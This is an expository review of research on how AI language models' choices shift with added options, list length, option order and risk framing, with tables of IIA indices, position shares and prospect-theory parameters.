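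Some economists instead prefer a random utility model in which the agent draws a new risk parameter for each choice and then follows it without error. This model rules out reversals on pairs by predicting that a risk-averse agent never picks the riskier of two lotteries with the same expected value. That prediction is too strict for an agent that makes mistakes, and the model still does not rule out compound reversals.

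In one of Sung and Wincelberg's examples, the three options have expected values of about 20, 21 and 22. The first almost always pays 20, the second 19 or 23, and the third 17 or 27, but the first two also have a tiny chance of paying only 10. The bolder agent always picks the second option. The extremely cautious agent usually does too, but it picks the first and the third in about 4% of runs each. It picks the third when it draws one of its highest risk parameters, which make it avoid even the tiny chance of 10. An even mixture of the first and third options is riskier than the second and has the same expected value, so the cautious agent takes on more risk overall.

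Utility families that can avoid reversals on pairs can also avoid compound reversals on menus of any size, under a class of models that includes Luce's rule. The developer still has to choose a model from that class, and the pairwise answers may not show which one is right.

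## Does an added option change the odds between the others?

The most direct test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is to offer a model two options, add a third, and compare the odds between the first two before and after. In 2026, researchers tested AI models' choices among investment portfolios, labels for customer messages, and watches, and IIA failed every time. How much this matters to a developer depends on the size of the shift. If a model prefers A to B by 200 to 1, and adding a third option changes those odds to 100 to 1, the model has violated IIA but will still almost always choose A over B.

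### Adding a portfolio worse than both others

Buchanan and Foster took pairs of portfolios and added a third with a lower return and higher risk than either. This third portfolio gives a model no reason to favour either of the others, unlike the decoys that cause the attraction effect, which are worse than only one option.

If D is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios, the model's score for that menu is

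IIA index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

The index is 1 if the odds stay the same and approaches 0 as the change grows. An index of 0.5 means the odds have tripled or fallen to a third. The average index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B), which corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B), which corresponds to a change of about 17%.

Gemma 4 scores worst of the twelve models on this measure and Llama 3.1 (8B) scores best, but their log-odds are on very different scales. An extra percentage point of expected return adds 1.482 to Gemma 4's log-odds and only 0.039 to Llama's. Because Llama's log-odds hardly respond to anything about the portfolios, Llama would get a high index even if the third portfolio greatly changed its preferences.

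Dividing |D| by the scale κ corrects for this. The result is the number of percentage points of expected return that would have moved the odds by the same amount. For Gemma 4, the result is 2.73/1.482, or about 1.8 points. For Llama, it is 0.16/0.039, or about 4.1 points. Llama therefore has the larger shift on this measure, although its |D| is smaller.

| Model | IIA index | Change in odds | Equivalent in points of return |
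|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.122 | 15.4 times | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 5.6 times | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.322 | 5.2 times | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.327 | 5.1 times | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 3.0 times | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0 times | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4 times | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 2.1 times | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 1.6 times | 3.0 |
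| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 1.4 times | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2 times | 4.1 |

The last two columns are rough calculations from each model's average index. Because of the formula's shape, converting an average index back into a shift underestimates the true average shift, especially for a model whose shifts vary widely from menu to menu. Gemma 4's true average could be well above 1.8 points, so the reversal is likely but not certain.

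The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also contain sampling noise, because Buchanan and Foster estimated the odds from 50 answers to each menu. When a model is evenly split between two options, log-odds estimated from 50 answers have a standard error of about 0.28. Two such estimates would differ by about 0.3 on average even if IIA held exactly, which would give an index of about 0.85 instead of 1. The open-weight models' figures have no sampling noise.

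Buchanan and Foster also trained three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to be almost risk-neutral, with κ set to 1, 2 and 4. The copies were otherwise trained identically, but their IIA indices were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. Some of this decline comes from the change of scale. Divided by κ, the shifts are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.28 points of return, so the menu effect grew, but by much less than one would infer from the raw index. Buchanan and Foster's explanation is that a model with a larger κ is more sensitive to the details of each option, so a new option makes it re-evaluate the others.

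The same correction changes the conclusion about the attempt to train a model to satisfy IIA. The training lowered Llama's index to 0.36 but also raised κ from 0.039 to 0.73. The menu effect fell from about 4.1 to 2.1 points of return, and to 0.1 with the added penalty for violations.

### When a shift in odds changes the choice

An added option reverses a preference only if it shifts the log-odds against the preferred option by more than their original value. The earlier portfolios had returns of 12% and 8% and standard deviations of 20% and 15%. According to the fitted formula, the 12% portfolio is better by 2.9 points for Gemma 4 and by 1.7 points for Llama 3.1 (8B). Suppose a third portfolio shifts each model's log-odds against the 12% portfolio by that model's typical amount. Gemma 4 still prefers the 12% portfolio because its shift of 1.8 is less than 2.9, but Llama switches to the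 8% portfolio because its shift is more than 1.7.

The added option's effect on actual choices depends on the temperature. Near zero, it changes Llama's choice but not Gemma 4's. At a temperature of 1, which Buchanan and Foster used, Gemma 4's share of choices for the 12% portfolio over the 8% one falls from 99% to 82%, which means about 17 more choices of the 8% portfolio in a hundred runs. Llama's share falls only from 52% to 48%, so its preference reverses but is close to even in both cases.

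Buchanan and Foster note that the models with the largest violations, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 (14B), also had a severe position bias, and they suspect the two problems are related. But their position bias index has the same form as the IIA index, so a large κ could lower both without any deeper connection. Some models also don't fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had one of the worst position biases but an IIA index of 0.802. Gemma 2 (9B) had little position bias and an index of 0.327.

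### Five kinds of added option

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, varied the kind of option they added. They tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text, a question and a list of answers and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, then made 299,463 calls to the model for less than seven dollars.

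The task was to label short texts, mostly by what a customer wanted. The researchers first offered Jev the correct label and the wrong label it was most likely to choose, then added a third. They measured shifts between the original two labels only on the 647 texts where each had a probability of at least 5%. Jev's answers vary between identical calls, so the researchers ran every list twice and subtracted the variation between identical runs.

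The table gives results for two collections of customer messages, one from banking and one covering many subjects. The typical shift is a root mean square, which ignores direction. A positive average shift is toward the correct label.

| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds, banking | Typical shift, many subjects | Average shift, both | Top choice changed, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
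| Random, same collection | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) failed for all five kinds of added label in both collections. Even the unrelated label, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds between the others by a factor of about 1.2, and the paraphrase changed them by a factor of up to 1.7. The last column covers all the banking texts, including those where one label was far ahead. Identical calls gave different top choices about 1% of the time, so most of the changes in top choice came from the added label. On the closely contested texts, adding a paraphrase changed the top choice 31% of the time, and adding any of the other labels changed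 it 14% to 16% of the time.

A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer. This is the similarity effect, as in the red bus/blue bus example, and the opposite of the attraction effect. The result doesn't rule out an attraction effect in Jev, because the added labels were similar to the wrong answer but not dominated by it. Rajput and colleagues leave testing dominated options to future work.

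The paraphrase allowed a direct test of the bus example. Before it was added, the correct label had an average probability of 0.656. Luce's rule predicts that adding a third label as probable as the wrong one would cut this to about 0.49. If Jev treated the paraphrase as a perfect substitute for the wrong label, the figure would stay at 0.656 and the two wordings would split the rest equally. With the paraphrase added, the probabilities were 0.640 for the correct label, 0.236 for the original wrong label and 0.124 for the paraphrase. The correct label's probability fell by only 0.016, close to what the nested models predict, but Jev did not treat the two wordings as equivalent.

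Longer lists produced larger shifts. When the lists were padded with labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift rose from 0.26 on a list of four to 0.68 on a list of 32 and 1.02 on a list of 255. A shift of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call barely moved the probabilities in the original question, so the cause seems to be the list of options and not the length of the request.

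Results from two other models suggest why the list matters. Kev-4B scores each option separately before turning the scores into probabilities, and its odds hardly moved, typically shifting by 0.01 to 0.03. When the researchers put all the options into a prompt for a general language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, and read off its probabilities, one extra option typically shifted the log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. An AI agent that reads a list of investments in its prompt is in the same situation as Qwen3.5-4B-Base.

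Scoring options separately also has drawbacks. Kev-4B follows Luce's rule closely, so it makes the same error as the rule does in the bus example. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the correct label's probability. Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label. This almost eliminated the menu effect, but the label with the highest probability of a "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the list. Seeing the other labels evidently helps Jev find the right one.

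### Choosing among eighteen watches

Even if an AI model's choices violate IIA, a richer random utility model might still describe them. Chang and colleagues tested the whole class of random utility models at once on GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They told each AI model to choose an Apple Watch to buy for itself from a list giving each watch's size, colour, material and price, and to reply with only a number.

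The eighteen watches form 153 pairs and 816 menus of three. Chang and colleagues used all of these and a random 3% of the larger menus, 8,807 menus in total. They gave each menu to each model 2,000 times, shuffling the order of the watches every time. They then found the random utility model closest to the observed choice shares and measured the distance between the two. A distance clearly above zero rules out Luce's rule, nested logit and every mixture of fixed rankings.

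The distance was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the test rejected random utility for both, with p-values of 0.000. With about 17.6 million answers from each model, the test could have detected trivial departures, so the size of the distance is more informative than the rejection. GPT-6 Luna's distance is equivalent to moving about 10 percentage points of choices from one watch to another on every menu, and DeepSeek's to moving about 5. Errors of this size would rarely change the forecast when one watch is a clear favourite but could easily change it when two watches are close.

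The test does not show which menus caused the failure. The models may have favoured middle options, been influenced by dominated watches (some watches differ only in price and colour), or used a different rule for long lists.

### Decoys and middle options

Fewer experiments have tested AI models with the decoys that researchers use on people. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose among job candidates described by their qualifications. Both showed an attraction effect, which was strongest when the favoured candidate was strictly better than the decoy. The effect depended on how the decoy compared with the other candidates, and the first experiment with GPT-4 and mechanical engineer candidates found no effect. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, favouring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications.

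Candidates worse than both of the others had little influence in that study. This does not necessarily contradict Buchanan and Foster's result for portfolios, because the two measures differ. If the odds of a model choosing one option over another are 100 to 1, a threefold change in those odds gives an index of 0.5 but moves the choice probability by at most two percentage points.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) lists decoys among the ways sellers could exploit AI shopping agents, citing evidence from Itzhak and colleagues that models trained to follow instructions show the attraction effect. Removing an option can also change the odds. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which put questions from a survey of social values to language models, gives an example about the importance of family. A model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7% when the list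 also includes "not at all important", but 75% and 15% without that last answer, even though it had attracted very little probability. The odds between these two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for the software package PrefGraph, describes a small test that is closer to an agent's everyday work. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, had to pick an action in five office tasks, such as routing support tickets and screening job applicants. Each task had five possible actions, which the model saw in all ten pairs and in five sets of three. At a temperature of zero, the model made up to 1,250 choices from sets of three, and 37 of them reversed a pairwise preference.

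Fifteen of the 37 reversals came from job screening. In one case, an applicant had five years of Python experience but no computer science degree. The model chose to arrange a phone interview rather than put the application on hold. When the menu also included automatic rejection, the model chose to put the application on hold, which had become the middle option. PrefGraph asked each question 20 times at a higher temperature, and only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers, so such reversals were not mostly noise.

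Most of this evidence comes from models that answer without reasoning first, and there is very little on how reasoning models respond to decoys. Reasoning does not remove every effect of presentation. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain themselves before choosing, position bias grew in all four, even relative to κ, but they did not repeat the IIA test with reasoning. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which studied agents that operate software through its graphical interface, a high reasoning setting weakened the pull of a default option mainly in larger models and strengthened the influence of other people's choices mainly in smaller ones. Unlike a decoy, neither of those nudges adds an option to the menu.

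### Forecasting a menu from its pairs

These tests all check whether the odds change, but a developer wants to know how wrong a forecast from pairs would be. One experiment measured this directly, though for labelling texts rather than risky choices. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) used Laya, a small open model that, like Jev, returns a probability for each option on a list. Laya chose between the correct label and each wrong label in turn, and then from the full list of 12 or 24 labels.

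The researchers predicted that Laya would pick the correct label from the full list if that label won all its pairs, and would make a mistake otherwise. They tested this on the released version of Laya and on one they had trained further, using labels for support ticket topics, for human resources (HR) requests, and for both combined.

| Labels | Version of Laya | Options | Forecast share correct | Actual share correct | Individual forecasts that were right |
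|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Released | 12 | 74.8% | 73.9% | 84% |
| Topics | Further trained | 12 | 91.9% | 92.5% | 94% |
| HR requests | Released | 12 | 80.6% | 83.4% | 87% |
| HR requests | Further trained | 12 | 82.8% | 86.0% | 91% |
| Both | Released | 24 | 65.4% | 67.6% | 78% |
| Both | Further trained | 24 | 75.0% | 79.7% | 86% |

The forecast of the overall share was good, within 4.7 percentage points in every row. The forecasts for individual lists were weaker. In the fifth row, 22% of them were wrong, but the errors in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Always predicting the correct label would have been right 67.6% of the time on the same lists, so using the pairs raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In the second row, using them raised it by less than 2.

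Khan and colleagues also used Luce's rule to combine the odds from the pairs into a predicted probability for the correct label. These predictions differed from the actual probability by 9 to 23 percentage points on average. In 22% to 38% of the cases where Laya chose a wrong label from the full list, the correct label had won all its pairs.

No study appears to have run the corresponding test for risk, which would fit a risk parameter to choices between two lotteries and then score its forecasts on larger menus of the same lotteries. The test would not be hard to run. For example, the formula fitted to Qwen 3 (8B) predicts that the model will pick the 12% portfolio from the earlier menu of three in 65% of runs, and a hundred runs would measure the actual share to within about 10 percentage points. For watches, the data for such a test already exist, because Chang and colleagues recorded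 choices from every pair and from thousands of larger menus.

Such a test would also show whether κ stays the same as menus grow. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proposes a model in which the logarithm of an agent's sensitivity to differences in utility, the counterpart of κ, can rise or fall linearly with the number of options. Sensitivity might fall if a longer menu overloads the agent and makes its choices noisier. It seems to have risen in Laya, where the gap between the scores of the correct label and a given rival grew each time the list doubled in length. For Qwen's menu of ten, Luce's rule gives the 12% portfolio a share of 24%. With the risk parameter unchanged, halving κ would lower that forecast to 16%, and doubling it would raise it to 48%.

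## Does a longer list of options change the choice?

Lengthening a list usually changes both the number of options and what they are. Luce's rule already accounts for the new options' quality, so a favourite can lose much of its share without any menu effect, as in the earlier forecast for Qwen 3 (8B). The number of options has its own effect only if it changes the odds between existing options or how the agent uses the list, for example by leading it to settle on an early option. Rajput and colleagues saw the odds change when they added unrelated labels to Jev's lists. Most other evidence on long lists comes from questions with a right answer.

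### Finding the right answer among more wrong ones

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions with exactly one correct option and lengthened the list of options from 5 to 160. The tasks included picking the passage relevant to a question, choosing a medical diagnosis, classifying scientific papers and assigning products to categories. They mostly tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. For the diagnosis task, they also tested GPT-5.4 and went up to 640 options.

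Accuracy fell in every task. The last column below is a forecast from Luce's rule, calculated from the accuracy on five options and assuming that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen.

| Model | Task | 5 options | 160 options | Luce's rule for 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Passages | 88.0% | 28.7% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Passages | 95.3% | 62.2% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | Passages | 99.3% | 91.2% | 78% |
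| Phi-4-mini | Diagnosis | 85.0% | 9.0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | Diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% | 62% |

Most of these falls in accuracy are smaller than Luce's rule predicts, even though they look like signs of overload. Under the rule, an agent that prefers the right answer to each wrong one by 263 to 1 is correct 98.5% of the time on a list of five, but only 62% of the time when there are 159 wrong answers. GPT-5.4 did better than this, and at 640 options it still scored 49.0%, where the rule predicts 29%. These predictions are rough, because accuracy falls more slowly than the average odds imply when a model finds some questions easy and others hard. Still, a fall in accuracy does not by itself show that a longer list changed the odds between any two options. Even an agent with one fixed ranking would do worse on longer lists, because they are more likely to include a wrong answer that it ranks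 above the right one.

Lin and colleagues also measured the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one, as a difference in log-probability. The margin shrank as the lists grew, mostly because the right answer's score dropped sharply while the strongest wrong answer's score stayed fairly steady. At 160 options, the average margin on the passage task was negative for both Llama 3.1 (8B) and Phi-4-mini. The researchers interpret this as a collapse of confidence in the right answer, but an agent that follows Luce's rule could produce the same pattern. Extra options take probability away from the right answer, and the strongest of 159 wrong answers is usually stronger than the strongest of four.

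The evidence that the models prefer early options is stronger. The right answers were spread evenly over the lists, so an unbiased model would pick from the first fifth of a list about 20% of the time. On the diagnosis task with 160 options, Llama 3.1 (8B) did so 81% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Qwen 3 (30B) 46%. The researchers then kept the wrong answers fixed and moved only the right one. Llama chose it less often the later it came, and the effect was larger in longer lists.

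A finer version with 80 passages first measured which wrong answer Llama favoured when the right one was missing, then inserted the right answer at different points. The later the right answer appeared, the more often Llama still chose that wrong answer. Luce's rule cannot account for this if each option has one fixed value, because the options stayed the same and only their order changed.

### Too many options or too much text?

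Adding options also lengthens the prompt, and earlier research had found that models can overlook facts in the middle of long prompts. To test the effect of length alone, Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text without changing the options. On the passage task, average accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 1.1 for Llama 3.1 (8B), and fell by 0.4 for Qwen 3 (30B). On the diagnosis task, it fell by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Neither the irrelevant text nor wordier wrong answers consistently reproduced the decline seen with longer lists.

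The irrelevant text was only about as long as 80 passages, and a model can ignore obvious filler more easily than a plausible option. The paper-classification task provides better evidence, because accuracy fell there too even though its 160 options take up only about 1,400 tokens.

The researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its prompt. Both models mostly picked early options, even though Llama's attention was fairly even across the list and Phi-4-mini's was concentrated on later options. Numbering the options in reverse, so that the first had the highest number, did not remove the bias. These controls make it unlikely that the models simply failed to retrieve the later text or favored small numbers, but they do not identify the cause.

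Asking Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 3 (4B) to reason step by step, or to criticise their own answers, did not prevent the decline. Both are small models, so this is weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would handle a long list.

### Legal questions in eight orders

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, measured instability instead of accuracy. They put each question in eight orders to two versions of Jev, twelve imitations of it and six language models. They counted a choice as changed whenever a model picked different answers to the same question.

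The collection included 500 legal examination questions, 125 at each of four list lengths. The two versions of Jev changed their choice on 20.8% and 21.6% of the questions with four options, and on 68.0% to 73.6% of those with 32. All six language models also changed their choice more often with 32 options than with four. On the 32-option questions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed its choice 64.8% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 97.6%.

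However, the four groups contain different questions, and those with 32 options may be harder. In the same study, Jev changed its choice on 28% to 30% of easy general-knowledge questions and 65% to 67% of hard ones, although all of them had ten options. That gap is nearly as large as the one between four and 32 options, which shows how much difficulty could matter. Across all the questions with four to ten options, the rate of changed choices showed no steady trend.

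Song and colleagues also repeated every question eight times with the options in their original order. Across the main collection of 1,700 questions, Jev changed its choice about 26 percentage points more often when the options were reordered than when the question was simply repeated. For the language models, the difference was only 2 to 7 points, so most of their changes were ordinary variation between runs. A longer list gives such a model more options to switch to between runs, even if their order doesn't affect its choice.

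### Shopping agents

When an agent chooses an investment or a watch, there may be no right answer and so no accuracy to measure, but the order of the options can still affect the choice. Shuffling a list normally gives an agent no new reason to prefer anything on it, so a choice that depends on the order does not reflect only a preference among the options. Position may matter more in these choices than in questions with a right answer, because the best few options are often close in value, while most wrong answers are plainly wrong.

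Position affects AI agents' choices even when there are only two options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shopping agents picked the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products differed little otherwise. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested longer lists in a simulated online shop called ACES. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to buy the one that would suit a typical person. The researchers randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. They fitted a version of Luce's rule in which a product's value depends partly on its place on the page.

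If all eight products were identical, each place should get 12.5% of the choices. The fitted estimates imply very different shares.

| Model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

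For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a page, and telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced them. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top.

Showing a pair in both orders cancels a constant position effect, but eight products have 40,320 possible orders. A developer has to sample some of them or estimate the effect of each position, as Allouah and colleagues did. That estimate may be out of date after the next model update.

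ACES also included some choices with a right answer. In one test, a single product had a rating 0.1 higher than seven otherwise identical ones. GPT-4o failed to pick it 71.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for random choice. When one portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's pairs had both a higher return and lower risk, the same model always preferred it. The difference fits the idea that long lists cause mistakes, but a rating gap of 0.1 is small, and the ACES agents had to read it from a screenshot.

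People also favour early options. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people who saw options in random order favoured the early ones far more than most of the language models did.

Allouah and colleagues always showed eight products. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of the list in a simulated market where AI agents searched for restaurants, messaged them and placed orders. The researchers scored each agent by the value of the orders that met the customer's needs, minus the prices paid. When the search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

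Most of these agents contacted only a few restaurants, even when the search returned 100, and they tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues suggest that longer search results led agents to contact restaurants that suited the customer poorly, and that those restaurants' offers could then arrive first. So the content of the list changed along with its length. To forecast such an agent's choice from pairwise tests, a developer would also need to know which restaurants it would contact and how quickly each would reply.

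People sometimes respond to a large selection by choosing nothing. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) notes that experiments do not find this consistently, and offers a model in which doing so is reasonable. If only one option is worth having, a longer menu makes it harder to find, so the chooser is more likely to give up before inspecting any. The ACES agents did not have the option of choosing nothing, because their instructions told them to buy something. A pairwise test that forces a choice cannot reveal this tendency either.

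### Sensitivity that depends on the length of the list

A longer list might also make an agent's choices noisier without favouring any place on it. The model proposed in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* allows for this. On any one menu, the agent follows Luce's rule with a value of exp(αV) for each option, where V is the option's expected utility on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The sensitivity α (alpha), the counterpart of κ, depends on the number of options, N:

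ln α = g₀ + g₁N.

If g₁ is −0.1, each added option lowers α by about 10%. If α is 10 on pairs, an agent choosing between an option with a utility of 0.8 and one with 0.6 picks the better one in 88% of runs. The list then grows by eight options, each with a utility of 0.4.

| g₁ | α with ten options | Best option | Second-best | Other eight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.3 | 98.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
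| 0 | 10 | 78.0% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| −0.1 | 4.5 | 36.6% | 14.9% | 48.5% |

The middle row is the ordinary forecast from Luce's rule. With a g₁ of −0.1, the agent picks one of the eight worst options in almost half its runs, although it would choose well in a pairwise test. It still picks the best option more often than any other, because changing α never alters the ranking. A developer who only needs to know the agent's most frequent choice would therefore forecast it correctly.

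The paper leaves the sign of g₁ open and does not estimate it. Its experiments used menus of different sizes, with a single α fitted to all of them. Estimating g₁ would require offering the same options on menus of different lengths, and a researcher could easily mistake position bias for noise. An agent that always takes the first option looks completely random when its choices are averaged over shuffled lists, even though it makes the same choice every time it sees a given order. Repeating each order several times would separate position bias from noise.

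The straight-line formula is also doubtful for long lists. With a g₁ of −0.1, α would be practically zero at 160 options, and the agent would choose at random. GPT-5.4's choices were far from random. Replacing N with its logarithm would give each doubling of the list the same effect, which seems more plausible.

### Making the agent choose by pairs or small groups

If long lists distort an agent's choices, a developer can avoid showing it long lists. Lin and colleagues split each list into small groups, asked the model to pick one option from each group, and repeated the process with the winners until one was left. With groups of five, a list of 160 options takes 42 prompts (32 + 7 + 2 + 1), as they report. On the passage task, this method raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B) from 57.5% to 71.0%.

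They also showed the model the whole list in several shuffled orders and then asked it to choose among the winners. This scored 76.5% with an average of only 5.8 prompts. But when they repeated the method with five sets of random orders, it averaged 54.4% for the same model, task and list length. That is below the 57.5% from a single prompt, so the benefit of shuffling is uncertain.

Splitting the list also has a drawback, because an option that loses in an early group cannot come back. The right answer reached the final round less often as the lists grew, and groups of ten or twenty generally worked better than smaller ones. Comparing two options at a time did not stop the decline. Suppose the best option wins any single comparison 99% of the time. In a knockout tournament of 160 options, it has to win at most eight comparisons and wins the tournament at least 92% of the time. If the program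 instead compares the current winner with each remaining option in turn, and the best option comes first, it has to win 159 comparisons and does so only 20% of the time.

The table gives the number of prompts each method needs. The two pairwise methods show every pair in both orders to correct for position bias.

| Method | 10 options | 160 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list at once | 1 | 1 |
| Groups of five | 3 | 42 |
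| Knockout by pairs | 18 | 318 |
| Every pair | 90 | 25,440 |

A knockout needs far fewer comparisons than testing every pair, but it doesn't reveal cycles. When three options form a cycle, the winner is whichever one is left out of the first comparison, so the order set by the program determines the outcome. Such cycles need not be rare. Ten options form 120 sets of three. If those sets resemble the ones Buchanan and Foster tested, a model with a transitivity score of 0.957, near the lower end of their results, would have cycles in about two of them.

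Comparing every pair reveals the cycles, but the program still has to resolve them. Besides the points system described earlier, Karnysheva and colleagues tried treating all the options in a cycle as equally good. This can discard a lot of information. Suppose an agent ranks ten options consistently, except that the lowest beats the highest. The wins then form a cycle through all ten options, so all ten count as tied. Under the points system, only the top two options tie with each other, as do the bottom two.

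The difference was large in their test of a car assistant, which had to judge the relevance of 40 objects in 23 situations. With GPT-4, merging cycles left only about two groups of tied objects on average, and the resulting order preserved 14% of the intended user's strict preferences, compared with 85% for the points system. Merging did better on a measure that also penalised the program for ranking one object above another when the user considered them equally good. When asked to rank all 40 objects in a single answer, GPT-4 produced a valid ranking in only seven of the 23 situations.

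Groups of five are a compromise between these methods and the full list. Predicting choices among five options from pairwise results requires much less extrapolation than predicting choices among 160. But if the agent's preferences form cycles or change with the other options shown, the final winner can still depend on which options the program put in the same group.

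## Does a risk attitude measured on pairs hold in other decisions?

An agent's work can differ from a pairwise test in more than the number of options. It may involve different probabilities, losses instead of gains, another person's money, or no list of options at all. An agent can satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) perfectly and still have a different attitude to risk in each of these cases, so a developer's forecast could fail even when there are only two options.

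### From one pair of lotteries to another

A utility function fitted to some pairs of lotteries reliably predicts other pairs only if the agent obeys the independence axiom. Suppose an agent finds a sure $3,520 exactly as good as an 80% chance of $5,000. The axiom implies that if both probabilities are divided by four, the agent should still find the options equally good, so a 25% chance of $3,520 should be as good as a 20% chance of $5,000. Many people violate the axiom by taking the sure amount in questions of the first kind and the larger prize in questions of the second, much as in Allais's example. A developer who had tested an agent with this pattern only on pairs that included a sure amount would overestimate its caution when every option is unlikely to pay out.

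Prospect theory allows for this pattern. A simple version scores a chance p of winning x as w(p)x^σ, where

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

If σ and γ are both 1, the score is the expected value. A σ below 1 makes the agent more cautious. A γ below 1 makes it overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Any γ other than 1 violates the independence axiom.

Ge and colleagues fitted this formula to the choices of 20 language models and 360 people. All their questions came from three pairs of lotteries.

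| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 and 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The frontier reasoning models in the study were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected value. The choices of frontier conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated at below 0.5.

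Under the parameters fitted to either GPT-5.1 or Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, an agent prefers the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, as a risk-neutral agent does. GPT-5.1's σ of 0.87 and γ of 0.81 suggest mild caution and distorted probabilities, while Olmo-3-7B-Think's σ of 1.33 and γ of 1.16 suggest the opposite. The two sets of parameters predict different choices only for lotteries that nobody tested.

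| Parameters | Sure amount as good as an 80% chance of 5,000 | Prize that makes a 25% chance as good as a 20% chance of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3,520 | 4,120 |
| Risk-neutral agent | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 4,320 | 4,090 |

An agent that obeys the independence axiom has the same amount in both columns. GPT-5.1's parameters imply the violation common in people, and Olmo's imply the opposite violation. The formula fits both models' choices almost perfectly, so a good fit to three pairs does little to help predict a fourth. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise estimates.

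A direct test of the axiom needs two matched questions, like Allais's. The first two pairs in the study each resemble half of a matched set that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, but the study omits the other halves, so its results don't show whether any of these models obeys the axiom. An agent that always maximises expected value obeys it, which is a reason to expect few violations from the reasoning models, at least when a question states the probabilities.

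Ge and colleagues also turned every prize into a loss. GPT-4.1's sensitivity to differences in score, the counterpart of κ, was 205 for gains but only 0.01 for losses. It therefore chose almost at random when facing losses, which a test using only gains would not have shown.

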